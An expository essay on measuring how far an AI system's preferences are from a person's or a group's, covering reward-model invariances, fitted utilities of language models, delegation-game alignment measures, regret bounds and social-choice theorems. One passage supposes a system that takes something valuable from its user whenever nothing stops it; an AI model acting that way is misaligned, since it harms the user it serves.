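Training chooses rewards r to make the observed judgments as likely as possible. That likelihood depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that adding the same prompt-dependent constant to both rewards doesn't change any predicted judgment. The data therefore provide no information about how answers to different prompts compare.

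Adding these constants is a simple case of potential shaping. The prompt is the starting state, the answer is the only action, and the final state has potential 0. Giving a prompt the potential −b adds b to the reward for each of its answers.

A valid comparison of two reward models has to give the same result when a different constant is added to a model's scores for each prompt. Suppose three models score two answers, A and B, to each of two prompts.

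| Model | Prompt 1, A | Prompt 1, B | Prompt 2, A | Prompt 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Across all four scores, the first model has a correlation of 0.88 with the second and −0.88 with the third. Yet the first and second models disagree about both pairs of answers, while the first and third predict exactly the same judgments. The first two models correlate highly because both give higher scores to the answers to prompt 1, but differences in scores between prompts have no meaning under Bradley–Terry.

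Subtracting each prompt's average score before calculating the correlation fixes this. The first model's scores become (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and its correlations with the second and third models become −1 and 1. For a task with one step, this subtraction is Value-Adjusted Levelling, where V is the average reward for a random answer. With more than two answers per prompt, both models must score the same answers, and the average must use the same weights for both.

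The scale of the rewards depends on how much noise the model assumes in people's judgments. The noise can be represented by a number β that divides the difference between two rewards, so doubling β and all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. Developers usually fix the scale by setting β to 1, but the size of the differences then also depends on how consistent the judges were. With β set to 1, a difference of 1 means that judges prefer the better answer 73% of the time. More careful judges with the same preferences might choose it 88% of the time, and training on their choices would produce a difference of 2.

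*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for tasks with many steps. If an agent chooses actions with a known amount of noise of this kind, its behavior determines its reward function up to shaping and redistribution, and multiplying the rewards by a constant changes that behavior. An analyst checking whether two models predict the same judgments, including how often judges will disagree, should therefore keep the scale. To compare only the preferences, the analyst should divide each model's centered scores by their vector length, as correlation does.

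One scaling factor for the whole model is enough if the judges were equally consistent on all prompts. If they were more careful about some prompts than others, the gaps between answers aren't comparable across prompts, and each prompt needs its own factor. If each prompt has only two answers and there are no ties, scaling each prompt separately preserves only which answer each model prefers, so the correlation is 1 minus twice the share of prompts on which the models disagree.

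## Measuring how far an AI system's preferences are from one person's

An analyst can read a reward model's scores directly, but has to infer a person's preferences from answers or choices. The same goes for most of the AI systems that people talk to. Comparing a system with a person takes five steps:

1. Choose the options, and give them weights if some matter more than others. The list should include the outcomes that the system could bring about for this person.
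2. Ask the person and the system the same questions.
3. Check that each set of answers is coherent enough for a utility function to describe it.
4. Compute the distance between the two utility functions.
5. Compare it with the distance between the person's own answers on two occasions.

Without the last step, the distance is hard to interpret. A distance of 0.2 is large if the person gives the same answers every time, but unremarkable if her own answers differ by 0.3 from one week to the next.

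### Asking the same questions

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the substance stays the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines people's ratings of how harmful various chatbot requests are. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.) The data include three pairs of requests that differ only in wording, so people with stable preferences should rate both versions alike. But small details can affect the ratings. In a request about a nuclear reactor, "boron control systems" may sound more alarming than "boron levels". The paper concludes that people form these judgments on the spot from whatever stands out in the wording.

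An analyst should therefore put several versions of each question to both the person and the system. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a similar design for language models. It starts with a general question about a preference, such as an attitude to risk, and adds paraphrases. It then varies the framing of concrete cases, such as a choice between two treatment programs, one of which saves 100 people.

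The measured distance also depends on which answers are permitted. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing one of two options. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers to stated-preference questions were neutral. A questionnaire that forces a choice would record all of these as strict preferences.

The study leaves out neutral answers before it calculates rank correlations, because too many ties would make the rankings useless. Leaving them out when measuring the distance between preferences would discard about half of the answers from some models and all of the answers from others, and would keep only the questions on which a model's preference is clearest. It makes more sense to count "equal preference" as a tie and "depends" as a missing comparison, and to report bounds on the distance.

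### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models choose coherently enough to have utility functions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then counted how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

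They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses x 84% of the time. The choices determine the means only up to a shift and a common scale, so the means need normalizing before anyone compares them with another agent's.

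To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. This chance was below 1% for the largest models. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time.

They also compared the fitted utility of a lottery with the expected utility of its outcomes, and found that the two were closer in more capable models. The test matters because the fitted utilities are based on how consistently a model chooses, which may not match its attitude to risk. A model that picks x over y 99% of the time is assigned a larger difference in utility between them than one that picks x 60% of the time, whether or not it would take greater risks to get x. An analyst who wants to measure the distance between preferences over lotteries has to check that the fitted utilities also predict choices between lotteries.

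When each question is asked in both orders, a model that always answers A will choose each outcome half the time and so appear indifferent. The analyst should count separately how often a model's choice depends on the order. A model with a low rate of cycles may still rank the outcomes differently if the question is reworded. Fitting one utility function for each wording and measuring the distances between them would test this directly.

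Mazeika and colleagues compared the models with one another using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of utilities. More capable models had more similar utilities, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. This comparison is better done after subtracting each model's average utility, which turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation. Without that step, the opposite utility functions (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) have a cosine of 0.71.

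They also compared models with more than 30 politicians and party averages on 150 policy proposals, and found that most of the models were close together. But a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the politicians to produce their answers. A short distance could therefore mean that a system resembles Llama rather than the politician, and only the politician's own answers can rule this out.

For each country, Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives. They report that the utilities of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, imply trading about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may answer that it has no such preference when someone asks directly.

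These exchange rates are sensitive to the slope a. If two countries have the same slope, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of their difference in b, divided by a. A rate of 10 requires a difference of 2.3 when a is 1, but only 0.23 when a is 0.1. An extreme rate can therefore reflect either a strong preference between countries or answers that barely depend on how many lives are at stake. A person who values all lives equally would disagree with the model in both cases, but for different reasons.

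### The measure for delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues developed a measure of alignment for delegation games, in which several people each leave their decisions to their own AI agent. Let û be one person's utility function and u her agent's. In symbols, their normalization is

normalized u = [u − c(u)] / n(u − c(u)).

Here c(u) is a number that shifts and stretches along with the utilities, such as their mean or the midpoint between the highest and the lowest, and n is a norm. Alignment is then

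1 − ½ n(normalized û − normalized u).

The part after the minus sign is the distance. It is the Pearson distance if c is the mean and n is Euclidean length. A constant utility function has no length to divide by, so it is normalized to a list of zeros. This puts total indifference at distance ½ from every other preference.

The measure is one of four. The others describe how capable each agent is, how similar the agents' preferences are to one another, and how well the agents cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues require the four to satisfy five conditions:

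- Alignment and capability can occur in any combination.
- An agent is perfectly aligned with a person only if their preferences are identical, and completely misaligned only if they are opposite. A group is perfectly aligned only if everyone in it has the same preferences.
- Fully capable agents achieve the highest total utility available to them. If each is also perfectly aligned with its person, the people achieve their highest total too.
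- If all the agents have the same preferences, they can all get their best outcome at once.
- Rewriting a utility function without changing the preference it expresses has no effect on individual measures. A similar rule covers the group's measures.

The first condition separates what a system prefers from how well it pursues those preferences. A travel assistant may share its user's preferences exactly and still book the wrong flight because it can't read a timetable. The third condition doesn't always hold as stated, because the agents' utilities also have to be in the same proportions to one another as the people's. This extra requirement is met automatically when there is only one person and one agent.

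The second condition requires the norm to be strictly convex, so that only the exact opposite is at the maximum distance. The largest absolute value in a list is a norm that isn't strictly convex. Under it, (−1, 0, 1) is at distance 1 from its opposite, (1, 0, −1), but also from (1, 1, −1), which ties the first two options instead of reversing them. If we instead subtract each list's mean and divide by its Euclidean length, the second distance is 0.97.

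### A worked example with two cars

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the measure with two self-driving cars that each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. Each car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, minus a congestion penalty if both take the same route. Their passengers weigh speed and comfort differently.

| Car 1's route, car 2's route | Car 1 | Passenger 1 | Car 2 | Passenger 2 |
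|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

To keep the numbers simple, the example uses the midpoint for c and the largest absolute value for n, even though this norm isn't strictly convex. The paper's formula for the midpoint has a minus sign where it needs a plus, but the calculation uses the correct value. All four midpoints are 3. Subtracting 3 and dividing by the largest absolute value of the results gives (0, 1, −⅓, −1) for car 1 and (−1, 0, 1, 0) for its passenger. The largest difference is 4/3, in the third outcome, so their alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The alignment between car 2 and its passenger is 5/6.

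With the mean and Euclidean length, the two figures become 0.24 and 0.90. In both calculations, car 2 matches its passenger much better than car 1 does. In the second, the correlation between car 1's preferences and its passenger's is −0.16, so car 1's preferences are closer to the opposite of its passenger's than to the passenger's own.

### The person's distance from herself

Suppose a user answers the same questions twice, and the two sets of utilities have a correlation of 0.81. The Pearson distance between them is 0.31. An assistant that always gives the same answers has a correlation of 0.72 with her first set, which is a distance of 0.37. Its preferences may be closer to hers than 0.37, because the errors in her answers add to the distance.

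If the errors are random and independent of everything else, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(R × S), where R is the correlation between the person's two sets of answers and S is the correlation between the system's two sets. Here R is 0.81 and S is 1, so the true correlation is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. The corrected distance is 0.32.

An assistant with exactly the user's preferences would have a correlation of 0.9 with her answers, and a distance of 0.22. This is less than the distance between her first and second answers, because both of those contain errors and the assistant's answers don't. So an assistant at a distance of 0.30 has not been shown to share her preferences, even though it is closer to her first answers than her second answers are.

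The correction doesn't work for errors that both sets of answers share. If the same misleading wording influences the user on both occasions, her answers will look reliable. Rewording the questions the second time is therefore a better test than repeating them verbatim. If the gap between the two occasions is long, her answers may look unreliable because her preferences have changed.

### How people and models rank principles

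In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared how people and AI systems prioritize 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. They used two datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers. HH comes from the AI company Anthropic, and PKU is about the safety of answers.

GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each principle. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different answers. Buyl and colleagues recorded which principles each choice agreed with and used these results to weight every principle, the way the Bradley–Terry model gives rewards to answers.

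They then ranked the principles by weight. The table gives the share of pairs of principles that each ranking orders differently from the ranking based on people's general choices (the normalized Kendall tau distance).

| Source of the other ranking | HH | PKU |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the dataset (Llama-3 8B) | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before training with a reward model | 69.0% | 51.3% |
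| Llama-3 8B after training with a reward model | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| People choosing the more helpful answer | Not available | 25.6% |
| People choosing the safer answer | Not available | 32.1% |

The reward models were much closer to people's preferences than the 50% expected by chance, but training Llama-3 with a reward model didn't bring it any closer.

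The last two rows provide the kind of baseline needed for the fifth step. On PKU, people's ranking changed by 26% to 32% when the question asked about helpfulness or safety instead of which answer was better overall. GPT-4o and Claude differed from people's general choices by about that much or less. The standard errors are around four percentage points, so the smaller differences between these figures mean little.

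Each human ranking in the study combines many people's choices, so the study doesn't compare AI systems with one person. GPT-4o was both one of the systems compared and the judge of which answers followed which principles. When every principle that distinguished between two answers favored the same one, people in the HH data still chose the other 28.9% of the time. Some of those choices may be mistakes, and others may reflect concerns that aren't among the 21 principles.

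### From distance to regret

A user usually wants to know how much she could lose by letting the system decide. Let p be the outcome she likes best and q the outcome the system brings about. For one person and one system, the limit that Sourbut and colleagues prove becomes

regret ≤ (ŝ/s) × [u(p) − u(q)] + 4K × ŝ × distance.

Here ŝ and s are the norms of the person's and the system's utilities after centering. K is large enough that no entry in a list exceeds K times the list's norm, and it equals 1 for the Euclidean norm.

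The second term follows from the definition of the distance, which implies that the two normalized functions differ by at most 2K × distance on any outcome. The system can therefore undervalue p and overvalue q by at most this amount each, or 4K × distance in total. Multiplying by ŝ converts the result to the person's own scale. With Euclidean length, the factor 4 can be reduced to 2√2, or about 2.8, because the largest errors can't occur on two outcomes at once.

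The first term covers poor choices by the system. It is zero or negative if the system picks its own favorite outcome, and can be positive if the system isn't capable enough to pick it.

Suppose each car in the example could decide both routes by itself. With the mean and Euclidean length, the limit on passenger 2's regret is 1.7, and her best and worst outcomes differ by 6. Her actual regret is 0 because she and her car have the same favorite outcome. The limit for passenger 1 is 3.0, which is useless because her best and worst outcomes differ by only 2. Her car would choose the second outcome in the table, and her regret would be 1.

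Sourbut and colleagues also tested their results on random games. They varied one of the four measures at a time from 0 to 1 and held the others at 0.9, with 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. People's average welfare rose as each measure increased, and alignment mattered more than capability. The pattern was similar in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at different levels, but the limits on regret became looser in larger games.

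One reason is that ŝ grows with the number of outcomes. If a person gives a utility of 1 to half of the outcomes and 0 to the rest, ŝ is 5 for 100 outcomes and about 16 for 1,000, even though she can never lose more than 1. The simulations also drew utilities at random, which spreads the differences between person and agent over all the outcomes, whereas a real system's errors may be concentrated on a few.

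### A short distance with a large regret

Suppose an assistant books one of 100 hotels. The user would be happy with 50 of them (utility 1) and unhappy with the other 50 (utility 0). The assistant assigns the same utilities as the user to 99 of the hotels, but fake reviews have led it to assign 1.1 to the remaining one, which the user would be unhappy with.

The correlation between the two utility functions is 0.976, and the Pearson distance is only 0.11. The Kemeny distance is 149, or 1.5% of its largest possible value. Yet the assistant will book the bad hotel, and the user will lose everything she could have gained from a good choice.

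A second assistant mistakes ten good hotels for bad ones and ten bad hotels for good ones. It gives 1.1 to one of the good hotels and judges the others correctly. Its Pearson distance from the user is 0.45, about four times that of the first assistant, but it books a good hotel, so her regret is 0.

The first assistant does so badly because it searches the whole list for the hotel with the highest utility, so it finds the one it overrates. If it had to choose from a random shortlist of five hotels, the misjudged one would be on the shortlist only 5% of the time, and the user's average loss would be about 0.05 instead of 1. The same distance can therefore do much more harm when a system searches through many options than when it picks from a few.

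Sampling can easily miss such errors. Sourbut and colleagues found that a sample of outcomes can estimate alignment fairly well in random games. But if the analyst tests a random 20 of the 100 hotels, the sample will miss the misjudged one 80% of the time, and the assistant will appear to match the user perfectly. A better check is to find the options the system ranks highest and ask the user about those. The analyst can then report the regret for the system's actual choice alongside the distance.

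### Scoring what the system does

When a person and a system both make choices that affect the result, they are playing a game. The correlation between their payoffs across all outcomes is one invariant measure of how closely their interests agree.

But the correlation also counts outcomes that will never occur. Suppose a user and an assistant can each work on report 1 or report 2. If both work on report 1, each gets a utility of 1. If they work on different reports, each gets 0. If both work on report 2, the user gets 0.8 and the assistant gets −1. The assistant does better with report 1 whatever the user does, so it chooses report 1. The user then does best by choosing report 1 too, and both get their best possible result. The correlation between their utilities across the four outcomes is still only 0.16, because the outcome where the assistant gets −1 counts as much as the one that occurs.

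Correlation is also symmetric, so it can't show that one player serves the other's interests without getting the same in return. Suppose the user picks a number a and the assistant picks a number b, each either 0 or 1. The user gets a + b and the assistant gets b − a. Both will pick 1, so the assistant's choice helps the user and the user's choice hurts the assistant. The correlation between their payoffs is 0, which reflects neither effect.

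An alternative is to score the system's action by what it does for the person. With the other players' actions held fixed, the score is

(person's actual utility − worst the system could have caused) / (best the system could have caused − worst).

In the game with the numbers, the assistant scores 1 and the user, judged by the assistant's payoffs, scores 0. In the example with the cars, both cars take the autobahn because it suits each of them better whatever the other does. Car 1 scores 0, since its passenger gets 2 and would have got 4 on the beachfront road. Car 2's passenger gets 3 on either road, so the formula divides zero by zero. A score of 1 is reasonable for Car 2, because it had no way to act against its passenger's interests.

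This formula doesn't include the system's own utility function, so it can be used when nobody knows what the system prefers, and it allows for a system that helps a person against its own interests. But a well-meaning system can get the same score as one that has no opportunity or no incentive to do harm. Suppose a system gains 2 by taking something worth 10 to its user. If nothing stops it, the system takes the item and scores 0. If the user can punish it by more than 2, it leaves the item alone and scores 1, even though its preferences haven't changed.

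A distance between preferences would reveal the conflict in both situations if the system's answers predict its behavior. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. In the other cases, an analyst who assumed the model would pick its favorite would have calculated regret for the wrong choice.

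## Combining several people's utilities without a common unit

An analyst can compare an AI system's preferences with those of each person it serves, which gives one distance per person. Measuring a single distance from "human preferences" requires one collective preference to compare against, so the analyst must first choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one.

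The result of adding up people's utilities depends on the arbitrary unit used for each person. Suppose one person gives options A and B utilities of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 2. The totals are 4 and 3, so A wins. If we multiply the second person's utilities by 10, the totals become 13 and 21, and B wins, although neither person's preference has changed. An invariant rule must give the same collective ranking when we rescale only one person's utilities.

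### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked what a rule can do when it uses only people's rankings. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in its entry on social choice:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual preference orderings.
- Ordering: the collective preference is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective.
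- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the collective's.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except ordering, because majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

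One proof uses groups that get their way whenever all their members agree. By the Pareto principle, everyone together is such a group. Split any such group in two, and suppose that the first part ranks x > y > z, the second ranks y > z > x, and everyone outside the group ranks z > x > y. Both parts prefer y to z, so the collective does too. If the collective also prefers x to z, the first part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. If not, the collective ranks z at least as high as x, so by transitivity it prefers y to x, and the second part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. By independence, the winning part would prevail on its pair whatever people thought of the third option. A further step, using the Pareto principle and transitivity, shows that it gets its way on every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a group of one person, who is the dictator.

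### Why cardinal utilities are no escape

Utilities over lotteries contain more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this extra information doesn't make Arrow's conditions compatible. In his version, independence means that the collective ranking of x and y depends only on everyone's utilities for x and y. If the collective ranking must also stay the same when each person's utilities undergo a separate positive affine transformation, any rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship must have a dictator.

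To see why, take two sets of utility functions for the same people, u₁, …, uₙ and v₁, …, vₙ, in which each person ranks x and y the same way both times. For each person i, let

aᵢ = [vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)] / [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)] and bᵢ = vᵢ(y) − aᵢuᵢ(y).

The two differences have the same sign, so aᵢ is positive. For anyone indifferent between x and y, we can use aᵢ = 1. The rescaled function aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ then equals vᵢ at both x and y. By invariance, the rescaled functions give the same collective ranking as the original ones. By independence, they also give the same collective ranking of x and y as v₁, …, vₙ. So the collective ranking of x and y depends only on each person's ranking of the two, and Arrow's theorem applies.

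One person may have utilities of 8 and 3 for x and y, while another has 1 and 0.9. Rescaling turns both pairs into 1 and 0. The gap between a person's utilities for two options can be measured only by comparison with a third option, and independence rules out using a third option.

### What each way out gives up

A rule can escape these results by dropping one of the conditions or by using utilities that are comparable between people.

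| Way out | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable units | Add up everyone's utilities | Requires evidence about whose gains are larger |
| Comparable levels | Choose the option whose worst-off person is best off | Requires evidence about who is worse off |
| A common zero | Minimize the number of people below zero, with one fixed person breaking ties | Requires a meaningful zero and ignores how far below it people are |
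| Normalizing each person's utilities | Add up utilities that run from 0 to 1 | Independence |
| Limiting the preferences allowed | Majority voting on tax rates, if everyone likes a rate less the further it is from their favorite | Universal domain |
| Leaving pairs unranked | Rank x above y only if everyone prefers x | Completeness |

Adding people's utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero, because shifting one person's utilities changes every option's total by the same amount. Suppose a new road would raise one resident's utility by 3 units and lower two others' by 1 unit each. A majority would reject the road, but it would raise total utility by 1 unit. It would also win, by 3 to 2, a vote in which each person's weight is proportional to what she has at stake.

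Normalizing each pair of options separately to preserve independence can lead to cycles, as Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Suppose 40% of people have utilities (0, 1, 2) for A, B and C, 30% have (2, 0, 1), and 30% have (1, 2, 0). Within each pair, each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the rule amounts to majority voting. B beats A with 70%, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%. Normalizing once over all three options avoids the cycle and ranks C first, B second and A third, but the ranking of A and C then depends on what people think of B.

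### Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 seems to justify adding utilities without any assumption about units. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state a version with two main conditions. Every person's preference, and the collective one, must satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as q, the collective must agree, and it must strictly prefer p if anyone does. The collective utility function then has the form

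w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where the weights w₁, …, wₙ can all be positive.

The proof starts from the fact that if two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the collective is too. The collective's expected utility therefore depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes all these numbers in the same proportions, so the dependence is linear, and the collective's expected utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities plus a constant.

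The weights are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. But they are unique only for a given choice of utility functions. If we multiply one person's utilities by 10, we have to divide her weight by 10. Equal weights therefore mean equal treatment only if everyone's utilities are already in the same unit.

The theorem also takes the collective preference as given and describes its form. It doesn't help an analyst find that preference, since any positive weights satisfy the conditions. As Durand and colleagues showed for two agents, every such weighted sum keeps the preferences that people share, so agreement alone can't determine the weights.

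Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with Sen's because Harsanyi's concerns one fixed combination of preferences. Once preferences can vary, a weighted sum must violate one of Sen's conditions. Fixed weights violate invariance, and weights that adjust to cancel each person's rescaling violate independence. Giving one person all the weight satisfies both conditions but makes that person a dictator.

Sen and Weymark also dispute that the theorem supports utilitarianism. The expected utility axioms only restrict how a person ranks lotteries, and any increasing function of expected utility represents that ranking equally well. The person's welfare may therefore be a curved function of expected utility. For example, someone may regard a move from a studio to a flat and a move from a flat to a house as equal improvements, yet refuse to exchange the flat for an even gamble between the studio and the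 house. If so, the collective preference does not maximize a weighted sum of welfare.

In *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, Hosoya (2023) compares Harsanyi's theorem with a similar one for utilities based on judgments about which improvements are larger. Where both theorems hold, the two kinds of utility must coincide for everyone. Hosoya finds this implausible because the concepts are so different, and concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is stronger than it looks.

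Unanimity about gambles is also weaker evidence when people disagree about the probabilities. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this spurious unanimity. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities. An analyst can specify those probabilities in a questionnaire, but not in most real decisions.

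### An example where two normalizations disagree

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights on people's utilities open, and a normalization fixes them. Suppose Petra has utilities P = (1, 0.1, 0, 0) over four options, and Quentin has Q = (0, 1, 1, 0). Both already run from 0 to 1. To give each a variance of 1, we divide Petra's utilities by their standard deviation, 0.42, and Quentin's by 0.5. We don't need to subtract the means, because that would lower every option's total by the same amount.

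| Option | Petra | Quentin | Total, range 0 to 1 | Total, unit variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option 2 wins under the range rule, and option 1 wins under the variance rule. Replacing option 1 with option 2 lowers Petra's utility by 0.9 and raises Quentin's by 1, so option 1 wins if Petra's weight is more than 1.11 times Quentin's. The range rule weights them equally, while the variance rule gives Petra 1.19 times Quentin's weight. Quentin's utilities are split evenly between the ends of his range, which makes their standard deviation as large as the range allows. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation therefore makes the gaps between Quentin's utilities smaller relative to Petra's.

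Both rules violate independence, because their ranking of options 1 and 2 can reverse even when nobody's utility for either option changes. If Quentin's utility for option 4 fell to −1, his range-normalized utilities would be (0.5, 1, 1, 0), and option 1 would beat option 2 by 1.5 to 1.1. If instead his utility for option 3 fell to 0, the variance rule would switch from option 1 to option 2, which would win by 2.55 to 2.38.

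The first change also gives Quentin a reason to lie. If his true rating of option 4 is −1, the range rule picks option 1, but he can get option 2 by claiming that option 4 is no worse than option 1. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalization that respects unanimity and has no dictator can be manipulated by lying and violates independence.

### The case for relative utilitarianism

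Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms for preferences over lotteries. The main change is to independence, which now lets the collective preference depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another.

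Karni and Weymark get the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a preference by probabilities. If Petra finds p as good as a 70% chance of her best option (and her worst otherwise), and q as good as a 40% chance, her strength of preference for p over q is 0.3. Their impartiality axiom requires the collective to be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

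If one person gains d from replacing q with p and another loses d, the weighted sum changes by w₁d − w₂d. The axiom requires this change to be 0, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must be equal.

The axiom is persuasive only if equal probabilities mean equal gains, and Karni and Weymark present that as a moral judgment. Their rule treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection based on expensive tastes. If one person is content with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar, the rule treats getting their favorite food as the same achievement for both.

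Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that the range rule gives too much influence to anyone who sorts options into just two groups. Their example combines moral theories instead of people, and a person's confidence in a theory takes the place of the number of voters. Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She is 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family.

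On the range scale, lying loses 1 under the absolutist theory, which is that theory's whole range. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving a family of five gains only 5 parts in 20 billion under utilitarianism. Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only one in 100 million.

### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalization because they think it gives everyone an equal say. They offer two ways to make that idea exact.

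The first argument measures a person's say by how far her utility function is from total indifference, meaning a constant function. Adding a constant function to a sum doesn't change how it ranks the options, and adding a nearly constant one has very little effect. In Euclidean distance, the nearest constant function equals her average utility, and the distance to it is proportional to her standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. If we instead measure distance by the largest absolute difference, the same argument leads to the range rule. Using the sum of absolute differences equalizes the average distance from the median utility. The paper concedes that Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right choice.

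The second argument for equal variances comes from voting power. Suppose we add one person's utility function, with a small weight p, to an existing collective utility function. This can reverse the ranking of A and B only if their collective utilities differed by less than about p times the gap between her own utilities for them. The chance of a reversal is therefore proportional to her gap. Her expected gain is that chance multiplied by the gap, so it is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance of her utility function, so people have equal expected gains only if their utility functions have equal variances.

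If we counted only the chance of changing the result, and not the gain, we would have to equalize the average absolute gap instead. The argument also measures gains on the normalized scale itself, so it shows that variance normalization meets its own standard of fairness, but not that one standard deviation is worth the same to Petra as to Quentin.

Equal say is easier to defend for people than for moral theories, because people can be treated unfairly. With theories, one could object that some have more at stake than others and that nobody can be unfair to a theory. A group may want to limit the influence of a member with extremely strong preferences even if it could measure their strength. But equal say also amplifies the preferences of someone who barely cares about the decision.

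The sensitivity to duplicates described earlier is a more practical problem because it can change the winner. If we list option 1 twice, Petra's standard deviation rises to 0.47 and Quentin's falls to 0.49. Option 2 then beats option 1 by 2.25 to 2.11 under the variance rule. Under the range rule, option 2 still wins and the totals stay the same.

### Measuring distance without settling the weights

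The range total and the variance total for Petra and Quentin have a Pearson distance of only 0.08, yet they rank different options first. For a system that will make a single choice, the weights can matter more than this distance suggests.

An analyst who can't justify any particular weights can calculate the distance for all of them. Suppose a system has the preference given by the range rule. Its distance from the collective preference is 0 with equal weights on the range scale. The distance approaches 0.57 as all the weight moves to Petra, and 0.44 as all the weight moves to Quentin. The analyst should therefore report an interval from 0 to 0.57.

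Even a wide interval can be enough to show which of two systems is closer to a group. A second system that cares only about getting option 4 is at least 0.83 from the collective preference, whatever the weights. The first system is closer to this group under any weighting of the members' utilities.

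## Comparing an AI system's ranking with a group's

An analyst who can't justify any weights for people's utilities can still compare rankings, which have no units. The analyst can either average the Kendall tau distances between the system's ranking and each person's, or combine the people's rankings into one collective ranking and measure the distance between that and the system's ranking.

### Two answers for the same system

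*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which two of five people rank red > green > blue and the other three rank blue > red > green. The table shows how many pairs each of four possible systems would order differently from these people.

| System's ranking | Reversed pairs, each of the two | Reversed pairs, each of the three | Total for all five |
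|---|---|---|---|
| Blue > red > green | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Red > blue > green | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Red > green > blue | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Blue > green > red | 3 | 1 | 9 |

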